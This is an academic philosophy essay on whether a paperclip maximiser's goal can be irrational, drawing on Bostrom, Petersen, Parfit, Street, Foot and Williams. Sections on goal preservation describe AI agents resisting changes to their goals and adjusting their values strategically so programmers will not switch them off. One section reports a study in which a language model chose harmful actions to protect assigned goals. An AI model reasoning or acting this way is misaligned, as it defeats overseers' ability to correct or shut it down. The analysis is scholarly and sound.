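A vague goal does leave something to work out, and Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that "maximise paperclips" is vague. His target is Bostrom's warning that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human being, might turn us all into paperclips. Petersen's argument runs as follows:

1. The goal of maximising paperclips leaves many questions open. Do staples count? Do clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap at once? Do clips count if nobody can ever use them, because all the paper and all the people have become paperclips?
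2. Designers could not answer every such question in advance, so the superintelligence would have to learn what its final goal was.
3. It would do this by looking for coherence among possible versions of the goal, ways of achieving them, and its beliefs about the world.
4. A coherent agent's goals must also fit with its future goals. Otherwise it will make plans that it later thwarts.
5. Software can copy itself, split and swap memories, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a distinct successor. What matters is that they share a continuing goal, or what Bostrom calls a "teleological thread".
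6. The thread also runs backwards, to the people who designed the system. It should therefore seek coherence with *their* goals. It would realise that they wanted paperclips for holding paper, and would aim to make useful ones.
7. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's. The system would therefore seek coherence among the goals of all creatures, which is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

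Petersen thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be extremely ethical.

Even this seems too optimistic. Petersen is right that the goal is vague, but an agent can make a vague goal precise without making it any kinder. The maximiser could coherently count 20-nanometre clips as paperclips, which would let it make far more of them.

The sixth step is the weakest. Agents may have reason to ensure that their successors share their goals, but it doesn't follow that they should adopt the goals of whoever made them. Petersen's later paper offers a good counterexample, describing evolution as having designed us to reproduce but denying that reproduction is our one true final goal. People who understand why evolution gave them sexual desires still use contraception. A maximiser could likewise understand why its designers wanted paperclips without caring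 about their reasons. Designers might build a system to defer to their intentions, but its deference would then come from its design, not from a general requirement of coherence.

The last step is also too quick, because two things can differ without a sharp line between them, as day and night do. If the system did take everyone's goals into account, it would need to weigh them against one another, as the Raiffas weighed research against culture, and it could coherently give its own goal nearly all the weight.

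### Learning a final end without a standard

Petersen's argument also needs an explanation of how anything could *learn* a final goal, a problem he returns to in *Machines learning values*. To learn, a system needs some measure of error. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen because it won more often when it kept the piece, and it will sacrifice the queen if that wins the game. Its measure of error is based on winning, a goal it did not learn.

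If a system changes a supposedly final goal because the goal does badly by some further standard, meeting that standard was its final goal all along. If it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary and does not count as learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

One way out is to give the system a fixed goal that it does not fully understand. Bostrom imagines telling an AI to realise the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. The AI might be 3 per cent confident that one utility function matches the description and 17 per cent confident that another does, and adjust these figures as it learns about the writer. Only its beliefs about the goal would change. Petersen accepts this as learning a final value, in the sense that Scrooge learned what happiness was.

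Petersen answers that overall coherence can serve as the standard. In 2016 he said coherence was too formal to count as a goal itself, but in 2020 he said we could call maximal coherence the agent's true, fixed and unlearnable final goal. Either way, he accepts that no agent can seek coherence alone, because it needs other aims to make coherent. He therefore proposes giving a system many simple rewards, for things like smiles, laughter and reports of happiness, in the hope that it will work out what lies behind them. He calls the difficulty of choosing the right rewards the "recipe problem".

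This is a reasonable suggestion for designers, but it weakens the earlier argument. If an agent needs the right initial rewards to become ethical, then its ends depend mostly on those rewards, not on its search for coherence. A system that started with rewards for the feel of wire and the sound of clips landing on a pile could seek coherence just as diligently and learn to value paperclips.

### An agent with one precise end

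Petersen acknowledges an exception to his argument. Designers might be able to define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, with a margin of error for each. An agent that wanted as many of these objects as possible would not have to learn its goal, so the argument would fail at the second step. In that case, Petersen writes, "we would still be in serious trouble".

He is inclined to doubt that such an agent is possible. Perhaps an agent's goal depends partly on the means it can use, so that a superintelligence, with its vast range of means, must have a complex goal. But AlphaZero is a counterexample to any simple version of this idea, because it can win at chess in an enormous number of ways, and we can define winning in a few lines.

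Goals about the physical world are harder to define precisely than goals in chess. If the agent discovered that its concept of an alloy rested on mistaken physics, it might have to decide what came closest to its old goal. It still would not need to consider whether anyone could use the clips.

### Reasons to preserve a goal

An agent with a precise end may also have a reason to resist revision. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. It therefore has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to its final goals, though not to its plans for achieving them. Bostrom calls this *goal-content integrity*. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper in decision theory, also finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires, even if we pick those desires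 at random.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a paperclip maximiser that considers maximising thumbtacks instead. It has to compare the two goals by some criterion. Because it hasn't switched yet, that criterion is how many paperclips each goal would lead to, so the comparison will probably favour its existing goal.

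Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals for this reason. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal, so it does not fail to take the means to any goal it has. This argument is correct but limited, on either reading of the means-end requirement.

But losing a goal is different from deliberately getting rid of it. If the paperclip maximiser plans to rewrite its goal tomorrow, it still wants paperclips today and believes the rewrite will lead to fewer of them, so its plan conflicts with an end it has now. The maximiser's goal can therefore change without making it incoherent, but it can't coherently arrange a change that it expects to result in fewer paperclips.

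### When an agent should change its goals

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might intentionally change its own final goals:

1. Other agents can see its goals. If they will not make deals with an agent they distrust, it may benefit from adopting a final goal of keeping its promises and letting them check that it has done so.
2. Others have preferences about what its goals are, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.
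3. It has preferences about its own goals. For example, it may want to become the sort of agent that compassion motivates.
4. Part of its utility function is costly to store and will almost never affect a decision, so it deletes that part.

He adds that human goals can be inconsistent and that some people may want to change theirs to reduce the inconsistency, but he doesn't suggest that rationality requires them to.

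Miller and colleagues focus on agents that have to deal with others. They think that an agent will usually change its utility function only if it expects to do better by its *old* utility function, cares how others will treat it, and has a utility function that others can at least partly observe. In their main example, a maximiser fears that its programmers will switch it off. To add our own numbers, suppose that if it keeps its goal, it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make a million paperclips, which is 100,000 on average. If it visibly gives equal weight to the programmers' wishes, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving to make 500,000, which is 450,000 on average. A maximiser that cares only about paperclips should therefore start to care about its programmers' wishes too.

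Bargaining can also give an agent an incentive to change its ends. Suppose two agents must agree how to split 100 dollars or get nothing. If one visibly changes its utility function so that it would hate to receive less than 80, the other will probably settle for 20. If both make this change, neither gets anything. An agent could also protect itself from blackmail by coming to hate giving in. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies will make lots of them out of spite.

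How much an agent should revise its ends depends on the other agents around it. Miller and colleagues think that an agent much more powerful than all the others does not need to change its goal, and that one with a few powerful neighbours will probably change it somewhat. If many equally matched agents are fighting to survive, each may have to give up almost everything it originally cared about.

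A series of such changes can end badly by the agent's original goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts the goal of making both. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because they expect the extra thumbtacks to make up for the lost paperclips. The former paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, though it judged each change to be an improvement at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that, to avoid this, it should have made the first change only if it also made itself unwilling to accept any later change that was worse by its original goal.

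These exceptions show that a coherent agent can have good reason to revise a final end, but the reason comes from the end itself. The maximiser learns to care about its programmers because this gets it more paperclips. If it were powerful enough to ignore them, it would have no such reason to care about them.

### How one language model settles conflicts

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested whether something like fixed weights describes the choices of a real AI system, Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to produce 252 conflicts. In each, the model had to either cause the harm to preserve its assigned goal or refuse and lose the goal. They measured its preference by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

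Separately, they asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. From its answers, they scored each goal's importance and each harm's severity. They then predicted the model's preference in each conflict by adding a fixed multiple of the goal's importance score and subtracting a fixed multiple of the harm's severity score.

This simple formula explained about 56 per cent of the variation in conflicts not used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23 per cent and severity alone 30 per cent. Allowing the effect of a goal to depend on the harm raised the figure only to 59 per cent. So the model weighed the goal against the harm at a roughly constant rate, at least when it had to answer with a single letter.

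The model's choices also depended heavily on how the researchers presented a conflict. In short fictional scenarios based on 94 of the conflicts, the model chose the harmful action 48 per cent of the time when it described its next step in a sentence, and 74 per cent when it had to act by selecting a software tool. In a simulated mailbox, the rate was 45 per cent when the prompt stated that the harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal, and 25 per cent when the model had to work this out. The rate fell to 3 per cent when the model also had to find the relevant messages, mostly because it never reached the point of resolving the conflict.

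A single set of weights therefore cannot predict what this model will do in every format. But its changing choices are not evidence that it revised its ends to reconcile them. The researchers assigned the goals in the prompt, and whether the model favoured the goal or refused the harm depended partly on how they asked.

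## Can a final end be irrational in itself?

The arguments so far concern possible clashes between a final end and an agent's other attitudes. A critic could instead say that some ends are irrational whatever else the agent wants. Hume denied this in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, where he wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is his lesser good to his greater.

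Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, attributes to Hume the view that reasoning concerns only beliefs, which can be true or false. A desire can't be false, so for Hume it is unreasonable only when it involves a false belief. Parfit answers that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. A desire can therefore be irrational in a simpler way, by giving the person who has it no reason to act on it. This is a charge of substantive irrationality. Parfit uses "irrational" broadly, to mean "open to rational criticism", and says that this is a matter of degree.

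Some of Hume's followers say that people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfill the desires they would have if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. Parfit imagines someone who meets these conditions, still prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger, and has a Doomsday Machine. On this theory, it would be rational for him to use the machine to avoid a scratch. A defender could reply that nobody who was thinking clearly would have such a preference. If that is true by definition, the defender has already assumed that the preference is irrational. If it is a prediction about people, it may be false, and even if it is true, the theory doesn't explain what is wrong with the preference.

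### Future-Tuesday-Indifference

Parfit's best-known example, which Bostrom later used in discussing the orthogonality thesis, is a man who very much wants his future to be pleasant and free of pain. He cares equally about every future day except Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds his pain in the normal way, but on other days he would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one the day after.

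The man has no false beliefs that could explain this choice. He knows which operation will hurt more and that he will be the one who suffers. He also knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. Parfit calls this pattern of concern *Future-Tuesday-Indifference* and thinks it is irrational because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

None of this makes the man incoherent. He takes the means to his ends when he phones the hospital and asks for a Tuesday appointment. He satisfies the enkratic requirement as long as he doesn't believe he ought to choose Wednesday. He can satisfy the axioms of decision theory too. Suppose the Tuesday operation involves 90 units of pain and the Wednesday operation 10, and his utility is minus the pain he will feel on days other than future Tuesdays. The operations then have utilities of 0 and −10, and a coin toss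 between them has an expected utility of −5. If he ranks all his options by expected utility, he satisfies every axiom. He could count as irrational under Broome's requirements of indifference, but only if we first decide that the day of the week doesn't matter.

On Monday the man would pay to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay to move it back, so he would pay twice and end up with his original appointment. His preferences at each moment are coherent, though some philosophers would count this reversal as incoherence over time. But Parfit objects to his preference on Monday, which would be just as strange if he never changed his mind.

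### Street's defence

Sharon Street uses the term *ideally coherent eccentric* for an imagined agent who has bizarre ends but is fully coherent. She thinks such agents need not be making any mistake, and defends Future-Tuesday-Indifference as an example. According to Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street distinguishes two ways of filling in the details of the case.

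On the first reading, the man's preferences change at midnight, as Parfit's description suggests. On other days he plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. Some of our unease may be moral, because he seems to be imposing agony on someone who objects to it.

On the second, his preferences are the same on Tuesdays as on other days. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that some bizarre evolutionary history has given him a weekly psychological cycle. Every Tuesday he becomes detached from his pain, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. He feels the pain but arguably doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so scheduling his operations for Tuesdays no longer seems so irrational.

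Street thinks Indy is odd because he is so far from human psychology, not because he makes any error. Her theory of reasons supports this view. She is a Humean constructivist, who thinks that a consideration is a reason for you if your judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgements about reasons. When judgements conflict, the more deeply held one prevails. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives her example of a woman who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili, and also conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. The chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Her judgement about her health prevails because it and a great many of her other judgements support each other.

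Street can use this theory to criticise an ordinary person who announced that pain on Tuesdays didn't matter. He would be mistaken by his own standards, because he would presumably have many deeply held judgements about pain that conflicted with his announcement, whereas Indy has none.

Chappell objects that Street has left out the most telling version of the case. Indy's detachment does not depend on what day he thinks it is. If we locked him in a dungeon with no way to tell the time, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So perhaps he prefers pain on Tuesdays only because it bothers him less, which is an ordinary preference. Chappell asks us to imagine instead an agent whose psychology is the same every day, and who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays because they are Tuesdays. To find out whether someone is indifferent in this way, we can offer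 a choice:

1. On Tuesday, a machine will give him the experience of intense suffering. It will first make him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain.
2. On Wednesday, the machine will give him moderate suffering.

An agent with genuine Future-Tuesday-Indifference chooses the first option. If Indy does too, his detachment can't explain the choice, and he no longer seems reasonable. If he chooses the second, he is not really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, so his case doesn't defend that attitude.

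Chappell is right that Indy does not vindicate Future-Tuesday-Indifference. But the purer case doesn't reveal any incoherence either, since an agent whose utility depends only on pain on other days should choose the first option. Street could accept that this agent will suffer terribly and still say he is making no mistake by his own standards. She would then have to rely on her theory of reasons, without a story that makes his choice look sensible.

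### The coherent torturer

Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula, who values torturing people, is a harder test for her theory. Danaher (2010), in *Objectivity and Truth*, describes how philosophers treat a version of him who tortures children. Kantians think no such agent could be fully coherent. Realists, who believe moral values are independent of anyone's attitudes, think he could be coherent but would be wrong to act on his values. Humeans accept that he could exist and could have a reason to torture.

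Danaher reports four replies from Street. The first is that Caligula's beliefs and values would have to be in perfect harmony, and probably no actual human's are. The second is that his reasons would seem less counterintuitive if we imagined him in full and vivid detail. The third is that we need not share his reasons, so we can still condemn him. The fourth is that we would be within our rights to stop him.

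The reply about vivid detail is much less convincing here than it was for Indy. Indy's choice came to seem reasonable when we learned that he might not suffer, but no detail about Caligula's mind makes the children suffer any less. The last two replies are better because they show that a Humean need not tolerate Caligula, just as someone who thinks the paperclip maximiser is rational can still try to switch it off.

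However, none of the replies identifies a mistake in Caligula's reasoning or in his values. If he is coherent and knows exactly what he is doing to the children, the Humean has to say that his cruelty is not irrational. This is a serious objection to the Humean view for anyone who thinks the children's pain is a reason for *him* to stop, but a weaker one for someone who thinks "cruel" is a severe enough criticism and "irrational" would add nothing to it.

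### Is the fault arbitrariness?

Perhaps Future-Tuesday-Indifference is irrational because it draws an arbitrary line. Parfit supports this explanation with two similar cases. One is a man who cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next 12 months, and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks in 11 months' time, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. The other is a man with *Within-a-Mile-Altruism*. He gives generously to victims of a flood less than a mile from his home, but not to people a mile and a quarter away.

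Parfit contrasts these cases with more common attitudes. Many people care less about pain the further off it is, which he thinks is perhaps defensible. Many also care more about their own community than about strangers, which he thinks is not irrational. The imagined men are open to clearer criticism because their concern drops suddenly at a point that has no significance. In each case, the drop depends on a "purely positional" property, such as a date or a distance, and not on anything about the suffering itself.

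We could also compare ends with scientific theories. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists should prefer the simpler one, and they would reject a theory of gravity that made an unexplained exception for Tuesdays. By analogy, an agent should not have ends with needless exceptions. But we value simplicity in theories partly because we think it helps us find true ones. A Humean denies that final ends can be true or false, so she can deny that a simple end is any closer to being right. The analogy is stronger if ends are attempts to identify what is worth wanting, but then an agent with a bad end has made a substantive error.

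In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell (2021) treats the pressure to avoid arbitrary distinctions as a structural requirement, because it governs combinations of desires. If pain is worth avoiding on other days, and it feels the same on Tuesdays, we should regard it as worth avoiding on Tuesdays too. A sophisticated Humean could accept this requirement, since it doesn't condemn any desire by itself. But Chappell points out that a man who is indifferent to agony on Tuesdays could also satisfy it by becoming indifferent to agony on every day. This would make things worse, so his inconsistency can't be all that is wrong with him.

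It is also doubtful that a content-neutral requirement could condemn the man at all. Suppose we invent the word "schmain" for pain on any day but Tuesday. The man can then describe his aim as avoiding schmain, with no exceptions. He could say that *we* have the complicated aim, because we want to avoid both schmain and pain on Tuesdays. To answer him, we have to say that pain is the more important category. Pointing out that his category depends on a date isn't enough, because many reasonable concerns depend on dates or relationships. A mother cares more about a child because it is *hers*, and a widower may care more about what he does on his wedding anniversary. We would have to decide which of these distinctions matter, and that is a question about reasons.

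The paperclip maximiser would pass a test of arbitrariness like Parfit's, because it values all paperclips equally, wherever and whenever they exist. The line it draws between paperclips and staples marks a difference between the objects themselves, and we can't dismiss that line as arbitrary without a view about whether the difference matters. If simpler ends were more rational, the maximiser would be more rational than almost any human being, since most of us care about friendship, fairness, music and much else, and favour some people over others for reasons we can't fully explain.

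### Counting grass and making paperclips

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes a man whose end is as simple as the maximiser's but much less alarming. His only pleasure is counting blades of grass on neat lawns and other regularly shaped patches of ground. He is otherwise intelligent and earns his living solving hard mathematical problems. Rawls says we would be surprised that such a person existed and would first consider other explanations, such as that he is neurotic and counts grass to avoid other people. But if he enjoys nothing else and there is no feasible way to change this, Rawls thinks that a rational plan of life for him will centre on counting grass, and that counting grass is therefore good for him.

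This conclusion is easier to accept than a defence of Future-Tuesday-Indifference, because the grass-counter enjoys himself. Parfit, too, thinks that people are never irrational simply for liking an experience, however odd their taste. He thinks it is irrational to desire something in no respect worth desiring, and even more irrational to desire something worth avoiding. The grass-counter gets pleasure, which is worth having, while the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays chooses agony, which is worth avoiding.

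The maximiser is not usually described as enjoying anything, so it is more like someone who counts grass without enjoyment. Even so, wanting paperclips is not obviously irrational on Parfit's test. He discusses Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket, simply because he likes the idea. Parfit calls this "an excellent whim". A modest wish for paperclips in odd places might be a similar whim.

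The maximiser's greater fault is that it cares about nothing but paperclips. If it only made them out of spare wire, few people would call it irrational. The man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays is also at fault for something he fails to care about. Parfit allows that rationality may *require* some desires, and that caring about other people's needs may be one of them, but he leaves the matter open, saying that having no concern for others, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". So one could agree with him about future Tuesdays and still deny that the maximiser is irrational to ignore us.

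A Humean who, like Sobel, counts future desires as well as present ones might also be able to criticise the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays without criticising the maximiser. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, sets out Sobel's principle that if you will later have a reason to get something, you now have a reason to help yourself get it. When Tuesday comes, the man will hate the agony and have a reason to avoid it, so on Monday he already has a reason not to book the operation for Tuesday.

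Shemmer objects that Sobel's defence of the principle is circular. Sobel says that following it serves one's concerns, but the dispute is about whether one's future concerns should count now. The principle also has the odd result that someone who loves ideas, but foresees that he will one day care only about money, would have to start helping his future self get rich. Shemmer thinks that future reasons only sometimes give us reasons now, whereas Street counts only present desires. Chappell adds that Sobel's principle explains at most why we have a reason to avoid future agony, not why we have a reason to *want* to avoid it. It would also give the same weight to an equally strong future desire to be in agony, or to count blades of grass robotically.

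Even if Sobel is right, his principle would not help a critic of the maximiser. The man on Monday is neglecting his own future self, who will object on Tuesday. As long as the maximiser keeps its end, its future self will want exactly what it wants now. The people it harms will object, but Sobel's principle does not transfer reasons from one person to another.

### What has the eccentric missed?

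The case against Hume rests largely on the strong impression that Parfit's man is irrational. This impression is some evidence that he is going wrong, but it does not show how. In everyday speech, we call people irrational for being inconsistent, for ignoring good reasons and sometimes just for being very strange. We may also fail to imagine the man as Parfit describes him, because it is natural to picture an ordinary person with one inexplicable gap in his concern. Street can agree that such a person would probably be mistaken. A similar problem arises with another case philosophers discuss, a fully coherent anorexic who would rather starve than gain weight. Real people with anorexia are often deeply distressed and conflicted about it, so it is hard to be sure that we are judging someone who is not.

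Street also challenges realists in general to explain how evolution could have given us the ability to detect values that are independent of our attitudes. In Parfit's case, animals that avoided injury only six days a week would presumably have left fewer descendants than animals that avoided it every day. So we would probably find Future-Tuesday-Indifference absurd whether or not everyone has a reason to avoid pain. This makes the impression of absurdity weaker evidence against Hume, though it does not show that the impression is false. A realist could reply that we know pain is bad from feeling it, and that this knowledge does not depend on an evolved hunch about what matters.

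The realist still has to explain what the eccentric has missed. Parfit's man knows how much each operation will hurt, whom it will hurt and when. Caligula may know everything about the children's pain. Chappell, following Parfit, answers that some things matter whatever we want, and that failing to care about them is a mistake like failing to proportion our beliefs to the evidence. But a person who ignores evidence risks false beliefs about the world, whereas Parfit's man could predict everything that will happen to him and still prefer the Tuesday operation.

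In his case, the realist can point to something he already recognises. He treats the way pain feels as a reason to avoid it on Wednesday, and also on Tuesday once the pain has begun. The realist can say that it will feel no different next Tuesday. The paperclip maximiser never treats pain as a reason, except when pain affects the supply of paperclips, and it may never have felt any. If it has a reason to care about our pain, it cannot discover that reason from its ends, so the realist needs some other account of how it could.

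## Which reasons decide whether a goal is irrational?

If substantive rationality is responding correctly to reasons, we can't tell whether the maximiser's end is substantively irrational until we know which reasons it has. Realists think the maximiser has a reason to care about our pain, whatever it wants. Many philosophers think an agent has a reason only if it connects with something the agent already cares about. Realists themselves disagree about whether an agent is always irrational when it ignores a reason that doesn't depend on what it wants.

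### Villainy without inconsistency

Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) starts from Kant's distinction between hypothetical imperatives, which depend on what someone wants, and categorical imperatives, which apply whatever he wants. If we think a traveller is going home and tell him he should take a certain train, we take this back when we learn he is going somewhere else. Moral judgements seem categorical, since we don't take back the claim that he should not steal when he tells us stealing suits him.

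Foot points out that rules of etiquette apply to people in the same way. Someone invited in the third person should reply in the third person, even if they think the rule is nonsense. A club secretary who has told a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room will not take it back on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow. Yet someone who doesn't care about etiquette may well have no reason to follow it. If morality is different, it must be because moral considerations give *everyone* a reason to act.

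Foot can find no good argument that immoral goals must be irrational. She writes that a man who sees no reason to obey moral rules "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, because she thinks people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes, and villains often don't. She suspects that our feeling that we *have* to obey morality comes from strict moral training. That feeling may be mistaken, just as a person can feel as if he is falling when he isn't.

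Foot thought that morality still had support. Someone who cares about other people's suffering has a reason to relieve it. Foot suggested that we think of ourselves as volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice. The paperclip maximiser is not one of these volunteers, and on this view we cannot show that it has any reason to become one.

### Owen Wingrave's reasons

Bernard Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1979) makes a more general case. An *internal* reason depends on the agent's motives, and an *external* reason would not. Williams uses the example of a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If his family insist that there is still a reason for him to join, they must mean an external one, and Williams doubts that such reasons exist.

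For Williams, the motives that can supply an internal reason include loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as desires, and they need not be selfish. Deliberation can also change an agent's motives. Someone who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it, because his wish to drink it rests on a false belief. He may also stop wanting something once he vividly imagines getting it. An agent can therefore have internal reasons it doesn't know about, as long as sound deliberation could lead to them from its current motives.

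The argument against external reasons runs roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be able to help explain his enlisting.
2. An external reason cannot do this by itself, because it is supposed to exist whether or not Owen has any motive to enlist. He would first have to believe that it was a reason.
3. He would also have to reach this belief by thinking correctly, and not just because his family's rhetoric had moved him. So if the reason exists, rational deliberation would give him a motive to enlist, whatever motives he started with.
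4. But deliberation has to start from some motive. If Owen can reach the new motive from his old ones, the reason was internal all along. If he can't, there is no rational way for him to reach it.
5. So there are no external reasons.

Williams adds that we can still call people cruel, selfish or inconsiderate. But someone who insists on talking about external reasons seems to be accusing them of irrationality as well, and Williams calls this accusation "bluff". On his view, the maximiser has a reason to spare people only if sound deliberation from its wish for paperclips could lead it to spare them, which might happen if they were useful to it.

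### Two senses of "irrational"

Worsnip argues that Foot and Williams both slide between structural and substantive rationality. He reconstructs Foot's argument along these lines:

1. If morality gave everyone reasons, it would be irrational to violate its requirements.
2. It is not always irrational to violate them.
3. So morality does not give everyone reasons.

The first premise is plausible if "irrational" means failing to respond to one's reasons. Foot supports the second premise by saying that villains need not defeat their own purposes, but this shows only that they can be coherent. She gives no argument that they are responding correctly to their reasons. Williams's remark about bluff has the same weakness.

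His longer argument depends on what "rational deliberation" means. If it means making one's attitudes coherent, believers in external reasons can reject step 3, because they never said that Owen could find such reasons just by doing that. If it means responding to all one's reasons, they can reject step 4. On their view, Owen could acquire a motive by recognising a reason, and ruling this out assumes that there are no external reasons to recognise.

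Worsnip also argues that our reluctance to call immoral people irrational is not evidence that they lack reasons to act morally. Suppose it is wrong to eat meat because animals suffer. Ben badly wants to avoid doing wrong, and he knows that animals suffer, but he believes without good grounds that their suffering doesn't matter much, so he eats meat. Even Foot and Williams should accept that Ben has a reason not to, since his own desire to avoid wrongdoing supplies one. Yet in one sense neither Ben nor someone who doesn't care about morality is irrational, since both are coherent.

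This is a strong reply to the two arguments, but it doesn't show that external reasons exist. Worsnip thinks anyone who agrees that morality makes demands on everybody should accept external reasons by default, since it would be strange if facts could create a requirement without creating a reason. Foot eventually changed her mind. In a later essay, quoted in the Philosophy Forum discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she explained that in 1972 she had taken for granted that reasons must be based on an agent's desires.

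### What a Humean can still say

A Humean about reasons, who thinks that all of an agent's reasons depend on her desires or other motives, can try to avoid the word "irrational" altogether. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, thinks that Williams did this and that most readers have misunderstood him. On Finlay's reading, Williams's argument rests on what "reason" means. To call a fact a reason for someone to act is to say that it explains why she would be motivated to act if she deliberated soundly, with no false beliefs and full use of her imagination. For example, the fact that a glass contains gin is a reason for a man to drink from it if it explains why he would want to after sound deliberation.

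If this is what "reason" means, the maximiser has no reason to stop just because people will suffer. Even if it deliberated soundly, it would not want to stop, so there is no such desire for their suffering to explain. This argument uses "irrational" in only one sense, but a realist can reject its definition of "reason". When she says that suffering is a reason to stop, she means that it counts in favour of stopping, not that anyone would be motivated to stop.

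The Humean therefore needs to show why we should care about reasons in Williams's sense. *What's Special about Humeanism* (Hubin 1999) gives the best answer. Hubin suspects that some philosophers have failed to move immoral people with "the club of immorality" and now want the bigger club of irrationality. But the charge of irrationality is powerful only because we make it from the agent's own point of view. Hubin calls this Humean kind of criticism "unshruggable". If we tell the maximiser that its new factory is wasting wire, it can't reply that it doesn't care, because wasted wire means fewer paperclips. If we instead tell it that rationality requires it to value people, it can dismiss rationality as easily as it can dismiss morality.

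Hubin is right that criticism has a special hold on an agent when it appeals to what the agent cares about. It doesn't follow that other criticism is mistaken. Someone who believes in astrology may not care whether his beliefs fit the evidence, so he can shrug off our criticism too, but his evidence still counts against astrology. A Humean could reply that reasons for belief differ from reasons for action, but she would then have to explain why only reasons for action depend on what we care about. Hubin himself says that his argument doesn't settle the matter.

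Some Humeans would rather not accept that an agent like the maximiser has no reason to spare us. Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, suggests that there may be reasons that *any* desire would be enough to explain. Suppose that Susan wants coffee and wants to talk about philosophy, and that philosophers gather where there is coffee. Each desire makes the fact that there is coffee in the lounge a reason for her to go there, so she would still have this reason if she lost either one. If every possible desire supported a certain reason, everyone with any desires would have it.

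This is less far-fetched if an action needs to help only a little. Schroeder imagines someone who wants to be home by six and can take an ugly but reliable route or a pretty one that gives her a 1 per cent chance of arriving on time. Her desire still gives her *some* reason to take the pretty route, because it is better in this respect than one that is certain to make her late. Similarly, sparing a person might slightly raise the chance of future paperclips, since she might one day help to make them.

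But melting her down would produce paperclips more reliably. To say that the reason to spare her is stronger, a Humean must therefore deny that a reason's strength is proportional to how much the action promotes the agent's desires. Schroeder denies this. He also holds that a desire can explain why a fact is a reason without being part of the reason. The maximiser's reason to spare her would then be that she would otherwise die, not that she might be useful. This would make the Humean theory much less favourable to the maximiser, but the argument depends on showing that moral behaviour serves every possible desire, which Schroeder admits would take a great deal of defence.

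### Must an agent be able to use its reasons?

Suppose the realists are right, and the maximiser's evidence gives it decisive reasons not to turn people into paperclips. Errol Lord denies that ignoring those reasons is enough to make it irrational. In *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), he holds that rationality requires us to respond only to the reasons we *possess*, which are facts we are in a position both to know and to use as reasons. Being able to use a fact as a reason takes a kind of know-how, which involves being at least somewhat disposed to do what the fact supports. The maximiser knows that its plans will kill people, but this doesn't dispose it to stop, so it doesn't possess that reason and isn't irrational when it carries on. According to Worsnip, Lord accepts this result for amoralists in general, and says that we can still condemn them, speak harshly to them and lock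 them up.

The condition is attractive in some cases. A beginner at chess can see where all the pieces are, and their positions may give him a decisive reason to sacrifice his queen, but we wouldn't call him irrational for missing that reason.

Worsnip objects that the condition excuses far too many people. He imagines a conspiracy theorist in a society like ours who believes the earth is flat. The man knows that scientists unanimously disagree with him, but he thinks they are part of the conspiracy. Hearing a scientist say the earth is round does not dispose him to believe it, and may make him more confident that it is flat. So he lacks Lord's know-how, and Lord has to say that his belief is not irrational. His story about the scientists may make his beliefs coherent, but they still go against his evidence, and most people would call his belief a standard example of irrationality.

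Lord could say that the flat-earther must have some weak disposition to trust scientists. But then the amoralist presumably has some weak disposition to respond to suffering too, so Lord could no longer excuse him. The condition also implies that a maximiser could be irrational if it felt a slight pull towards sparing people and resisted it, but not if it felt no pull at all. This is backwards, since a maximiser that feels no pull is even worse at responding to its reasons.

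### Could any evidence support the attitude?

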